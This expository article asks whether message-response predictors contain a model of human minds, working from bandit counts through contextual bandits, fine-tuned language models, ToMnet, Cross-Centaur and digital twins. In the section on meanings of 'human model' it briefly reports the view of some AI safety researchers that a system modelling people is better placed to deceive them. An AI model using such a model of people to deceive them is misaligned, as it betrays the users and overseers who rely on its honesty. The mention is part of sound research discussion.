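# Generalization to unseen people and situations as the line between response statistics and a human model

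## What a response table records and what a human model would add

Clinics, charities, newspapers and advertisers often try several wordings of a message on the people who receive it and keep the one that works best. The simplest software for this keeps a response table, which records how often people responded to each message the sender tried and has no entry for untried messages. More advanced software uses a response predictor, a trained system that predicts a reaction for any person and message it can take as input, including combinations the sender never tried. Few people would call a response table a model of the human mind, but it is much less clear whether a good response predictor contains one. Researchers in machine learning, psychology, economics and the study of animal minds have each faced a version of this question.

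The running example is a clinic with three text messages, A, B and C, that remind patients to book a vaccination. If the clinic sent each message to everyone, 10% of its patients would respond to A, 12% to B and 8% to C. The clinic does not know these rates. It can send each patient only one message, and it wants as many responses as possible.

### A bandit algorithm on three messages

Computer scientists call this a multi-armed bandit problem. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) traces the name to a gambler facing several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay out differently. The gambler sees only what the chosen machine pays, just as the clinic sees how a patient reacts to B but not how that patient would have reacted to A. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options, shifting towards those that have worked well while still trying the others.

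One of the simplest is ε-greedy, which Foster and Rakhlin (2023) set out in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*. The letter ε (epsilon) stands for a small probability that the designer picks in advance. For each new patient the algorithm goes through four steps:

1. Divide each message's responses by the number of times the clinic has sent it, which gives an estimated response rate.
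2. With probability 1 − ε, send the message with the highest estimated rate.
3. Otherwise, pick one of the three messages at random and send that.
4. Add the result to the counts.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the clinic starts by sending each message to 100 patients. A gets 10 responses, B gets 12 and C gets 8. The next patient will get B with a probability of about 93% (0.9 plus a third of 0.1), and A or C with a probability of about 3% each. If the patient gets B and ignores it, B will have 12 responses from 101 sends, its estimated rate will fall from 12% to 11.9%, and nothing else will change.

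The algorithm needs the random step, even though it looks wasteful. Suppose the clinic had sent each message once and only the patient who got A had replied, which would happen about 8% of the time. A's estimated reply rate would be 100% and the other two would be zero. A's rate would fall as more patients ignored it but never reach zero, so a clinic that always sent the current leader would send A forever. Foster and Rakhlin use a similar example to show that a purely greedy algorithm can fail however long it runs.

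After 9,000 more patients, if B keeps its lead and people respond at their usual rates, the clinic will hold roughly this:

| Message | Sent | Responses | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| B | 8,500 | 1,020 | 12% |
| C | 400 | 32 | 8% |

The random draws sent A and C to about 300 patients each, which led to about 18 fewer responses than sending B to everyone would have. Only six counts remain in storage, since the rates can be calculated from them. The algorithm never used the wording of the messages or anything about the patients, so it would have run the same way if A, B and C had been three colours of envelope.

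### What the clinic can and cannot learn from the table

The clinic can see which of its three messages did best on average among its own patients, but the ranking is uncertain. With 400 sends, A's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 13%, a range that includes B's. A bandit algorithm rarely tries losing options, so its estimates of their rates are imprecise.

Raw response rates can also mislead when the groups being compared were enrolled at different times. *The AuTOMATIC trial* (Currie, Totterdell and colleagues, 2026) assigned 9,993 parents at 20 Australian clinics to one of 12 vaccination reminders or to none, using software that shifted new parents towards the reminders that were doing better. Of the 1,110 parents scheduled to get a message about the benefit to the community a week after the due date, 44% had their child vaccinated on time, compared with 45% of parents assigned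 no reminder. The trial dropped the no-reminder group early, and on-time vaccination declined in later periods, which probably explains much of why the reminder looked no better. Once the researchers adjusted for date, clinic and the child's age, the odds of on-time vaccination with that reminder were 1.29 times the odds without one, though they found no single best message.

The clinic's table cannot answer other questions, such as how well an untried message, D, would work. Foster and Rakhlin stress that in a basic bandit problem, the result of one option carries no information about any other. Their version of the algorithm gives an untried option an estimated rate of zero, but this is a placeholder rather than a forecast that D will fail.

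A different population raises the same difficulty. Currie and colleagues warn that their results may not hold outside the fairly well-off Australian areas where most of their clinics were. The clinic could split its table by age, sex and so on, but the table would grow very fast. Ten yes-or-no facts about each patient would make 1,024 rows per message, most of them nearly empty. Albrecht and Stone (2017) describe this rapid growth in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey of how AI systems predict one another and people.

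The table also doesn't show why B won. *It's how you say it* (Berliner Senderey, Kornitzer and colleagues, 2020) compared nine appointment reminders among 161,587 patients of Clalit, Israel's largest health care organization. When the text mentioned that missing an appointment without cancelling delays treatment for others, 14.2% of patients didn't show up, compared with 21.1% with the usual text. The researchers call this the "emotional guilt" message, and guilt may well be the reason, but they recorded attendance and cancellations, not feelings. A patient who felt no guilt but learned from the text that cancelling was useful would look the same in the data.

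Finally, the table contains almost no information about any particular recipient. A response rate of 12% could mean that every patient has a 12% chance of responding, or equally that 12% of patients always respond and the rest never do.

### Response predictors and how to score them

A response predictor could take the text of D and a few facts about a patient and predict a number, say 14%, though the prediction may be wrong.

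Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, describe a system at Meta that scores new promotional texts with a small language model trained on past experiments. They used the scores to help write and choose candidates, then used a bandit algorithm to test 50 emails on 5.1 million recipients. The email the predictor scored highest came 43rd, but its 30 highest-scored emails included five of the six that beat the best email written by a person. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) reports a similarly mixed result for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Phrasing a news headline as a question lowered real click rates by 0.116 percentage points, while the model's predictions implied a drop of 0.045 points, less than half the real effect.

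Such systems can be judged with a score for probabilities, commonly negative log-likelihood. This is the average, over everyone, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what each person actually did. Lower is better. Suppose that 12 of 100 patients respond to B. A predictor that gives each of them a 12% chance scores 0.367. A second predictor gives 20 patients a 40% chance, and 8 of them respond. It gives the other 80 a 5% chance, and 4 of them respond. It scores 0.293. Both predictors are right about the group as a whole, so the lower score reflects differences between individuals that the second one captures. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply. A patient who responds after a forecast of 0.1% adds 6.9 to the sum before averaging.

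The score means little if the predictor has already seen the answers. A system that memorized what each past patient did could score a perfect zero on those patients and be worthless for the next one. Researchers therefore keep some data held-out, which is to say out of training and for testing only. Lee and colleagues offer a good illustration. They trained two scoring models on separate sets of past experiments and had a text generator revise advertisements under the guidance of one of them. After one round of revision both models scored the new texts higher than the first drafts, by 0.32 and 0.36. After three rounds the guiding model still showed a gain of 0.28, but the gain under the held-out model had shrunk to 0.16. The later revisions had begun to exploit quirks of the guiding model. (The judge here was a second network and not the public, so the result shows overfitting and does not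 show how readers would have reacted.)

What researchers hold out also matters. If they hold out some patients of the same clinic, a good score shows only that the predictor works for more patients like the ones it was trained on. Holding out whole messages, clinics or kinds of request is a much harder test.

### Four things "human model" can mean

Part of the disagreement about response predictors is verbal, because people use "human model" for at least four things.

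The thinnest kind of human model is a summary of responses. Albrecht and Stone define a model of an agent as any function that takes in some of the agent's observed history and returns a prediction about the agent. A frequency count meets that definition, so the clinic's table is already a human model in this sense. Their standard example is "fictitious play", a method from 1951 in which each player of a game expects the opponent to choose each move as often as they have in the past.

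"Human model" can also mean anything that predicts human behaviour, regardless of how it works internally. Kumar and Garrabrant use the term broadly in *Thoughts on Human Models*, and their example is a machine-learning model that accurately predicts whether people would approve of described outcomes. Some AI safety researchers, including these two, want more work on advanced AI that doesn't use human models, partly because they think a system that models people is better able to deceive them. The definition matters to AI safety researchers because it determines whether this proposal covers a network that has learned from clicks or approvals.

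In a more demanding sense, a human model represents people's mental states. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) describes AI designs that explicitly store the beliefs, desires and intentions of those they deal with. A neural network has no such labelled slots, though something inside it might serve the same function. Good predictions alone do not show whether it does. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) distinguishes matching people's behaviour from matching the computations that produce it, and a system could do the first without the second.

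The last sense is a simulation of a mind. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) contrasts holding a theory about other people with putting oneself in their place, which means taking on their beliefs and desires and seeing what one would do. A system that did this in enough detail might itself raise moral questions, a worry that Kumar and Garrabrant list.

From here on, "human model" means something inside a system that stands for what people perceive, believe, want or tend to do, and that the system uses to predict them. The definition covers both representations and simulations. The words "tend to do" almost make the table count too, since its row for B records a tendency. The proposed line only makes sense if a tendency has to apply to more than one message, as a dislike of keeping others waiting would.

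### The proposed line as an argument

The case for drawing the line at generalization can be put as follows.

1. A response table has no entries beyond the cases tried, so it cannot predict any others.
2. A system that predicts people accurately well beyond the cases it learned from must contain structure that it shares with them: something in the system must vary as something in the people varies.
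3. Structure of that kind, when the system uses it to predict people, is a human model.
4. Therefore a system that predicts people accurately well beyond the tried cases has a human model, and a response table does not.

Premise 1 is close to true by definition. The clinic could still guess that D will do as well as the average of the other three, or decide that D resembles B and predict 12%. Albrecht and Stone describe methods that make the second kind of guess, using a similarity rule to relate new cases to stored ones. The extrapolation then comes from the rule, so it matters what the rule is based on.

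The argument depends mostly on premise 2. In its favour, Albrecht and Stone point out that it can be hard to generalize from what an agent has done without knowing its preferences. One remedy is to assume that the agent has a goal, infer that goal from its choices, and use it to predict new ones. If the clinic concluded that B won because patients dislike holding up other people's care, it could expect a new message with the same appeal to do well. Against the premise, a predictor might succeed through a shortcut, a statistical cue that gives correct predictions on a test without the ability the test was meant to measure. For example, if texts that name a date get more responses, a network that had learned only this could be right about many new messages without representing anything about what patients want. The experiments on unseen people, unseen situations and new combinations bear on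 how well a system can predict using such cues.

Premise 3 is partly a choice of words, but the dispute over whether chimpanzees read minds or merely behaviour suggests that it is more than that. The two directions of the conclusion also need different support. Failure to generalize does not show that a system lacks a human model, because the system may just have a poor one. This hardly matters for the clinic's table, since anyone can see that it contains only six counts. A large network is harder to inspect, so the argument relies on tests.

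One possible test is transfer, which is accurate prediction in cases that differ in kind from the training data, such as patients in another country or a request to give blood. A second is compositional structure, which means that the system builds predictions for new combinations from reusable parts. For example, a system trained on guilt appeals in vaccination texts and deadlines in dental texts can predict reactions to a dental text with a guilt appeal. A third is counterfactual accuracy, which means correctly predicting what a patient who ignored text A would have done if the clinic had sent text B instead. This kind of question belongs to the highest of the three levels into which the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions.

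*Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025) proposes a related list of requirements. It argues that matching behaviour is not enough, and that simulated people should reason causally, build their reasoning from reusable parts and revise their beliefs. These requirements concern how the system reasons, while transfer and counterfactual accuracy concern its predictions. Inferring one from the other requires premises 2 and 3.

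## From separate counts to a network that scores new messages

The argument for the line contrasts a table that makes no predictions about untried cases with a system that predicts well beyond its data. Engineers have built a range of systems between these two, which differ mainly in how much a response to one message, or from one person, changes the prediction for another.

### Counts, groups and shared features

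The clinic's plain table pools all patients, so it gives a person who has never had a text the same forecast as everybody else, 12% for message B. It shares no information between messages, so it has no forecast for message D. Engineers call this the cold-start problem, and it arises for new people as well as new messages. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) uses the term for website visitors with no reading history. The simplest fallbacks are to show such visitors random items or the most popular ones, but *Cold-start Problems in Recommendation Systems via Contextual-bandit Algorithms* (Nguyen, Mary and Preux, 2014) says that both often do badly.

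Keeping separate counts for groups of people is one step up from the plain table. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (Lee and Kang, 2026) describes a Korean webcomic service that shows readers' comments to attract new readers, and counts clicks separately for eight groups defined by sex and age. A 20-year-old woman who is new to the service gets the forecast for her group. A new comment still starts with no data in any of the eight groups.

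A contextual bandit replaces the cells of the table with a formula that uses features, meaning numbers that describe the person, the message or both. In the simpler version of Li and colleagues' algorithm, LinUCB, the formula is

E[r | x] = xᵀθₐ

Here r is the response (1 or 0), and E[r | x] is its expected value, which is the probability of a response. The list x contains the person's features, θₐ is a list of weights for message a, and xᵀθₐ is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. The algorithm estimates the weights from past responses and keeps them close to zero while data are scarce. It then adds a bonus to uncertain forecasts, so that it tries messages on kinds of people it has little data about.

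With ten yes-or-no facts about each patient, the clinic would need 11 weights per message (one of them a constant) instead of 1,024 rows, and it could still make a forecast for a patient whose combination of facts was new. This method assumes that the effects of the facts add together. But message D would still start with all its weights at zero, because each message has its own weights.

The second version of LinUCB adds a part that all messages share:

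E[r | x, z] = zᵀβ + xᵀθₐ

The list z describes the person and the message together, and β is a single list of weights for every message. Suppose C is a bare reminder, A names a date and B mentions that missed appointments delay other patients. The clinic's rates fit a baseline of 8%, plus 2 points for a date and 4 points for mentioning others. If D mentions other patients in new words, the shared part gives it 12% before the clinic has sent it to anyone. D's own weights then absorb whatever is peculiar to D as responses come in. (Three weights can fit any three response rates exactly, so the fit is no evidence that the weights are right. Evidence would have to come from D.)

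Li and colleagues tested both versions on a log of about 36 million visits to Yahoo's front page, in which Yahoo had picked articles at random. They scored each algorithm only on visits where its choice matched the article shown. The table gives click rates as multiples of the rate for random choice, first when the algorithms learned from all the data and then from 1% of it.

| Method | All data | 1% of data |
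|---|---|---|
| Counts per article | 1.594 | 1.354 |
| Counts per article and reader group | 1.781 | 1.398 |
| Features, separate weights per article | 1.795 | 1.382 |
| Features, some weights shared by all articles | 1.730 | 1.482 |

Shared weights helped most when each article had little data of its own. With plenty of data they were a slight handicap.

### Features that a network learns

LinUCB can use only the features that someone chose for it. Text embeddings remove much of the work of choosing them. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The network learns to do this from large amounts of general writing. The clinic would then fit a regression that predicts its response rates from these numbers. A message saying "someone else could use your slot" might get numbers close to B's even though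 the two share hardly any words, and the regression could forecast a response rate for any text.

The last step is to fine-tune a language model, which means continuing its training on the response data. This training changes the features themselves to fit what people respond to.

In *LOLA*, Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024) compared these methods on headline tests from Upworthy. Between 2013 and 2015, this American publisher randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article. The data cover 17,681 tests, 77,245 headlines and 277 million views. They trained on 12,376 tests and used 3,263 others to measure how often each method picked the headline with the highest click rate.

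Random choice would have been right 33.0% of the time. GPT-4, a leading OpenAI model at the time, reached 37.9% without examples and 40.0% after seeing two solved examples. It scored almost as well (38.8%) when the answers in the examples were wrong, so it had probably learned the format of the task from them and little about readers. A linear regression on OpenAI's embeddings reached 46.3%, and a fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, reached 46.9%. The gain from fine-tuning is better measured against a regression on Llama's own embeddings, because both methods then start from the same network. That regression reached only 42.8%, 4.1 percentage points below the fine-tuned model.

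Ye and colleagues concluded that language models could not replace experiments, but the models they tested are now old. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, returned to the same archive in November 2026. They trained on tests from before October 2014, predicted the results of later ones, and left out several months in which a fault had disrupted Upworthy's random assignment. Their main task, picking the winner from two headlines whose click rates clearly differed, was easier.

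| Method | Pairs right |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B, an open model, asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
| Regression on words and word pairs | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked which headline got more clicks | 72.1% |
| Regression on embeddings | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on clicks | 86.5% |

A much stronger general model thus still did worse than a very small one trained on clicks. Part of the reason is that general models are wrong about which headlines these readers click. Qwen3-8B, for instance, favoured headlines with a question mark, which tend to get fewer clicks, until Jung and An fine-tuned it.

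On the harder task of picking the best headline in a test, their best model was right 47.0% of the time, compared with 25.1% for guessing. No method could get near 100%, because in a third of the test experiments no two comparable headlines had clearly different click rates.

The last two steps do not always rank in the same order either. *Comparative Analysis of Low-Rank Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2026) also fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter model to pick winning headlines, and it did worse than a regression on embeddings, by 35.7% to 42.8%. A system further along the range can forecast more kinds of cases, but its forecasts are not necessarily better.

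Giving a language model explicit descriptions of people does not guarantee that it will predict their responses well. In *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, Maiorano (2026) had GPT-4.1 score headlines in the roles of ten invented people with different demographics. On 188 Upworthy tests with a clear winner, the panel's average score picked the winner 42.0% of the time. When GPT-4.1 took the role of a generic reader instead and gave the same number of scores, it picked the winner 61.7% of the time. The panel did better on Reddit posts, but that comparison was less carefully matched. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) report that simulated customers correctly predicted the direction of 67 past marketing tests about 70% of the time, which was not clearly better than simple baselines.

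### A forecast as imagined recipients

A sender does not have to choose between forecasts and counts. One way to combine them is to turn the forecast into pseudo-counts, which are responses from imagined recipients. Suppose a predictor gives D a response rate of 12%. The clinic enters this as 100 imagined recipients, 12 of whom responded, and adds real recipients to the same count:

estimate = (real responses + 12) / (real recipients + 100)

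If none of the first ten patients respond, the plain table's estimate for D is 0%, while the combined estimate is 12/110, or 10.9%. If 90 of the first 1,000 respond, the combined estimate is 102/1,100, or 9.3%, against 9.0% from the real data alone. If 900 of the first 10,000 respond, the two estimates differ by less than 0.03 percentage points.

The clinic chooses the number of imagined recipients according to how far it trusts the predictor. *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (Pershin, Golovanov and colleagues, 2026) analyses the trade-off. More imagined recipients steady the early estimates, but the error from a bad forecast then takes longer to shrink. With m imagined and n real recipients of equal weight, a predictor that is off by b shifts the estimate by about b × m/(n + m). If D's true rate is 9%, the forecast is 3 points too high, and 0.27 points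 of that error remain after 1,000 real recipients. In a small trial on news articles, a single run of 100 choices, forecasts from GPT-4o mini cut the bandit's losses by 19% when the model was asked how likely the reader was to click each article. With a more abstract prompt, the forecasts increased the losses by 9%.

LOLA, the method named in the title of Ye and colleagues' paper, works on this principle. The fine-tuned Llama model forecasts a click rate for each headline, and the algorithm counts this forecast as 1,000 imagined views. Ye and colleagues chose that number by trying several on separate data. The algorithm then calculates two optimistic estimates for each headline, one from real clicks alone and one that includes the imagined views, and keeps the lower. It shows the headline with the highest remaining estimate. Using the lower estimate limits how often the algorithm shows a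 weak headline that the language model has overrated.

Such algorithms are usually judged by regret, the number of clicks lost compared with showing everyone the best headline. Ye and colleagues report clicks instead, which gives the same ranking because, with a fixed number of views, more clicks mean less regret. They simulated readers by treating each headline's recorded click rate as its true rate. The table shows how many more clicks LOLA got than each alternative.

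| Views per headline | Than a plain bandit | Than the language model alone | Than an ordinary A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.0% | 0.1% | 8.7% |
| 400 | 4.0% | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 5.0% | 5.1% |

At 50 views per headline, LOLA did no better than always showing the headline the language model ranked highest, because there were too few clicks to correct the model's ranking. By 1,000 views, the language model alone did worse than even the plain bandit.

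Lee and Kang found a similar decline in a live test with about 595,000 webcomic readers per condition. GPT-4.1 scored comments for their appeal to men and to women, and the service entered each score as 40 imagined views. The scores made no clear difference to the click rate over a comment's first ten views, but raised it by 9.5% between 10 and 49 views and by 3.1% beyond 200. A second set of scores, for how well a comment conveyed what was special about the comic, lowered the click rate by 4.2% beyond 200 views. The service split its counts between eight groups and dropped them after a week, which left fewer real clicks to correct those scores. If 200 views are spread evenly, each group has only 25 real views to set against 40 imagined ones.

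Because of this fading, a test for a human model has to use forecasts made before the data arrive. Once D has gone to 10,000 patients, a system with an excellent predictor and a system with none will treat it in almost the same way. The fading is not a flaw in the predictor. Someone who knows a friend well can guess whether the friend will like a film, but will still drop the guess once the friend has seen it and hated it.

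LOLA and the version of LinUCB with shared weights differ in what they update when a forecast fails. LOLA's language model stays fixed while clicks come in. If readers ignore a headline that had a high forecast, that headline's estimate falls, but the next headline of the same kind gets the same inflated forecast until somebody retrains the model. In LinUCB, the same failure changes the shared weights, β, and therefore the forecasts for other articles. A system that represented what readers want should behave more like LinUCB, because evidence about a want is relevant to every message that appeals to it. During a test, LOLA is closer to a response table with a fixed forecaster attached than to such a system.

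### Does the first shared feature mark the line?

If the line between response statistics and a human model falls somewhere on this range, an obvious place for it is the point where messages first share a feature, because that is when an untried message can first get its own forecast.

A regression on message length shows what is wrong with this. Suppose C has 12 words, A has 20 and B has 28. The clinic's response rates then exactly equal 5% plus a quarter of a percentage point per word. This rule gives 11% for a new 24-word message, whether the message is about vaccination or is a recipe for soup, and 105% for a 400-word message. The rule has two numbers, compared with the table's six, and neither has anything to do with what patients think about vaccines or about other people's waiting times.

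Rules like this can do well. Longer headlines tended to win at Upworthy. Jung and An also trained Qwen3-8B to judge from the title and category whether a short video was in the top or bottom quarter for likes per view. The model was right for 71.8% of 942 videos. A regression on length alone was right for 68.6%, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

A defender of the line can answer that the argument required accurate prediction well beyond the cases tried, not just a number for every text. Jung and An's data support this answer. On a further set of 621 videos, chosen so that length gave no clue, the regression fell to 49.3%, no better than chance, while the language model did 15.3 points better. So the language model had learned something besides length. That could still be another shortcut, and each suspected shortcut needs its own test of this kind.

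The length rule also makes it harder to define a human model. Its quarter of a point per word represents people's tendency to respond more often to longer texts, and it applies to every message. We could accept the rule as an extremely thin human model, which would make the difference between response statistics and a human model a matter of degree, or we could require the shared feature to track something about people and not only about texts. Li and colleagues' system comes closer to meeting that requirement. They described each Yahoo reader with a list of numbers fitted to past clicks and used these lists to sort readers into groups. Each number can be read as how much the reader likes one category of article. A liking for politics is a trait of the reader, and it helps predict responses to articles that nobody has clicked on yet. But the formula that uses it is the same kind of weighted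 sum as the length rule, so we can't tell whether a system has a human model just from the fact that it has shared weights.

The Upworthy predictors have nothing like those lists of tastes. The archive records each headline's views and clicks but nothing about its readers, so, as Jung and An point out, their fine-tuned models describe how an audience responded as a whole. A model could judge every pair of headlines correctly and still be unable to distinguish one reader from another.

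## Predicting people the system has never seen

A response table can predict how new people will respond as a group. The case for the line therefore started from too strong a premise, that a table cannot predict anything beyond the cases tried. Every patient who joins the clinic next month is a new case, but if the clinic sends message B to 1,000 new patients, about 120 should respond, because 12% of earlier patients did and the new ones come from the same population. So a good score on held-out people is not by itself evidence of a human model, since a table of six counts can achieve one.

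### Same population, different population, one individual

A harder test uses people from a different population. Suppose that 8% of the clinic's younger patients and 16% of its older ones respond to B, and that the two groups are the same size. The clinic's table forecasts 12% for a clinic in a retirement town where three-quarters of the patients are older. If people of the same age respond alike in both places, the true rate there is 14%. A response predictor that takes age as an input will predict this correctly, and so will a table split by age, once somebody reweights its rows to match the new town. Neither will help if the older people in the two towns differ in a way the clinic did not record.

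Person-specific prediction is a different kind of task, in which the system forecasts what one new individual will do from a little evidence about them. For example, a patient who ignored two guilt appeals and then answered a text that named a date is probably more likely than most to answer the next text that names one. Researchers can test whether the system uses this history by replacing it with someone else's. If the forecasts for the patient are just as good, the system was not using the history to tell people apart.

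### How a network adapts to an individual

The value of a little evidence about a person depends on how people vary. If all the clinic's patients are equally likely to respond, a patient's reply to one text doesn't help predict whether they will reply to the next. If some always respond and the rest never do, one reply is enough to predict that the patient will always respond. To learn quickly about a new person, a system must first learn from many others how people tend to differ.

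An early network that did this was ToMnet, which Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) described in *Machine Theory of Mind*. It predicted simulated agents moving around small mazes, and it had three parts:

1. A character network turns each past episode of an agent's behaviour into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. The total is a summary of the agent.
2. A mental-state network summarizes what the agent has done so far in the current maze.
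3. A prediction network takes both summaries and the current layout, and outputs a probability for each possible next move.

Training adjusts the weights of all three networks so that the weights encode what the agents have in common. When a new agent arrives, the weights stay fixed and only the summaries change.

In the simplest experiment, each agent had its own fixed probabilities of going up, down, left or right or staying put. A number α controlled how habitual the agents were. At 0.01, nearly every agent had one favourite move, and at 3 most agents mixed their moves. The best possible forecast for a move is

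(times the agent has made it + α) / (all its moves so far + 5α)

The calculation is the same as for the clinic's imagined recipients. After an agent moves left once, the forecast probability that it moves left again is 96% in the habitual population and 25% in the mixed one. After training on 1,000 agents, ToMnet made forecasts close to these without being given the formula. A network trained on one population did worse on agents from another, but one trained on both learned to allow for both.

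In this experiment, the summary only has to hold how often the agent has made each move, which is a response table for a single agent. Predicting a specific person in one unchanging situation therefore requires only counts of their past moves and a sensible starting assumption.

In the next experiment, each agent preferred one of four coloured objects, and walls and objects were in new places every time. An agent that had gone left in one maze might need to go right in the next, so counts of its moves were not enough to predict its behaviour. After observing a new agent for one complete episode, ToMnet could predict which object it would head for in an unfamiliar maze. When Rabinowitz and colleagues limited the network's summary of each agent to two numbers, agents with the same favourite object had similar summaries, although the training never labelled any agent's favourite. ToMnet predicted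 that an agent that had gone out of its way to reach a distant object would seek that object again from anywhere. Its prediction was less confident when the agent had taken the nearest object, because some agents in this population took whatever was close.

A further experiment adapted a test for children in which someone moves a toy while its owner is out of the room, and the child has to say where the owner will look. The agents could see only the area around them, and objects sometimes changed places out of their sight. ToMnet was given the whole maze, yet it predicted that an agent that had missed a swap would return to where it had last seen its favourite object. It did so even when no objects had moved during training. It was imprecise about what an agent could see, though, and predicted that distant changes would affect agents somewhat more than they did.

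ToMnet fits the argument that generalization separates response statistics from a human model. The network's internal state varied with the agents' preferences, and the researchers could confirm this because they had built the agents and knew what each one wanted. Nobody has that knowledge about people, who also want many more things than the four coloured squares the agents chose among.

### Cross-Centaur: from one task to another

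The closest equivalent with real people comes from Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*. They recruited 601 people in the United States to complete decision tasks online. There were 12 tasks in four families:

- In bandit tasks, people choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs.
- In tradeoff tasks, they weigh rewards against risk or delay.
- In structure tasks, they learn categories, estimate quantities or pick the odd one out.
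- In social tasks, they divide money or contribute to a shared pot.

Each person did all three tasks in two of the families, assigned at random. The researchers made Cross-Centaur by fine-tuning the open model Qwen3-8B on data from about 80% of the participants, and they tested it on the rest. The model receives a description of one task, a record of what a person did in it, and a description of a target task. It then uses this information, along with any choices the person has already made in the target task, to predict their next choice there.

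Cross-Centaur had a lower negative log-likelihood than the comparison model in all four families. Asano and colleagues call the comparison model Centaur, but it is Qwen3-8B retrained on the original Centaur's data, which do not link one person's behaviour across tasks. The original is a much larger model, and its ability to generalize is in dispute. Cross-Centaur may have done better because it learned about individuals, or only because it had more training on these 12 tasks.

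The swap test separates the two. Asano and colleagues gave Cross-Centaur the person's own record from the first task, another person's record from that task, or no record. The last column below is the share of the total gain that disappears when the record is someone else's. For the bandit tasks, the total gain is 0.810 − 0.774 = 0.036, of which 0.798 − 0.774 = 0.024, or 67%, depends on having the right person's record.

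| Target task | Own record | Another person's | No record | Person-specific share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 0.774 | 0.798 | 0.810 | 67% |
| Tradeoff | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.889 | 69% |
| Structure | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.804 | 25% |
| Social | 1.065 | 1.119 | 1.125 | 90% |

Although the shares are large, the gains are small. In the bandit tasks, the typical probability that the model gave to people's choices rose from roughly 44.5% with no record to 45.0% with a stranger's record and 46.1% with their own. One reason is that even with no record, the model has some evidence after a few choices in the target task.

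These averages also mix three situations, because the record sometimes came from the target task itself. The paper's appendix lists each situation separately. The next table shows how much worse the predictions were when a stranger's record replaced the person's own.

| Target task | Record from the same task | Record from another task in the family | Record from another family |
|---|---|---|---|
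| Bandit | 0.042 | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| Tradeoff | 0.130 | 0.075 | 0.002 |
| Structure | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| Social | 0.121 | 0.036 | 0.005 |

A per-person table could produce effects like those in the first column, since it would only have to continue a habit within one task. The middle column is better evidence of something more general, such as a taste for risk that shows up in both lotteries and card games. The effect almost disappears in the last column, where knowing how somebody plays a slot machine barely helped the model predict how that person would divide money. Asano and colleagues interpret their results as showing that individual tendencies carry over both within and between families, but their appendix supports only carryover within families. With a record from another family, Cross-Centaur's advantage over the comparison model must come almost entirely from what it learned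 about the tasks and about people in general.

Asano and colleagues also used probes, which are small separate networks that predict a fact from a model's internal activity. The model received a person's behaviour from one task, and the probes predicted whether that person scored above or below the median on some tendency in a different target task, such as risk-taking. Guessing would be right about half the time. For tradeoff tasks, with a record of behaviour from the same task family, the probes were right 74.9% of the time on Cross-Centaur and 54.2% on the comparison model. Most other results were much weaker. With a record from another family, accuracy on Cross-Centaur was 60.9% for bandit tasks, 47.7% for tradeoff, 63.2% for structure and 55.3% for social tasks.

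The 63.2% is puzzling because, for structure tasks, a record from another family made no person-specific difference to the predictions. The network may have held some information about the person that it did not use. A human model, as defined earlier, has to be something the system uses to predict people, so the evidence for one must include both a successful probe and a positive swap test. Both results are clearly positive only for tradeoff tasks within the family.

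The researchers also left each task out of training in turn and tested on it. Cross-Centaur outperformed the comparison model on nine of the 12 tasks and did worse on three (choosing between lotteries, picking the odd one out and dividing money with a stranger). The average improvement was about 0.006.

### Digital twins of real people

In this literature, a digital twin is a language model that receives a detailed record of one real person and answers new questions as that person would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test so far in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They started with Twin-2K-500, a public data set of 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. They invited these people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article, and 1,784 took part.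 GPT-4.1 then answered the new questions for each person, with that person's earlier answers in its prompt.

The researchers scored the twins on accuracy and correlation. Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, measured as a fraction of the answer scale. Correlation measures, for each question, whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers.

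| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (answers drawn at random) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The question only | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of answers thus added no detectable accuracy over 14 demographic facts, though they did help to rank people. Ranking can improve even when accuracy doesn't. Suppose two people of the same age and background rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. A demographic model guesses 3 for both and is off by one point each time. A twin that guesses 3 and 5 is also off by one point each time, but it ranks them correctly. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better than GPT-4.1.

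Peng and colleagues describe five distortions. The twins varied less than the people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their answers reflected demographic stereotypes and were closer to the demographics-only model's answers than to the actual people's. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Their answers were too favourable to technology and showed too much trust in other people. Finally, their answers were too rational and too well informed. The twins showed a strong default effect (a tendency to stay with a preselected option) in a well-known published experiment but none in a new one, which hints at memorized research.

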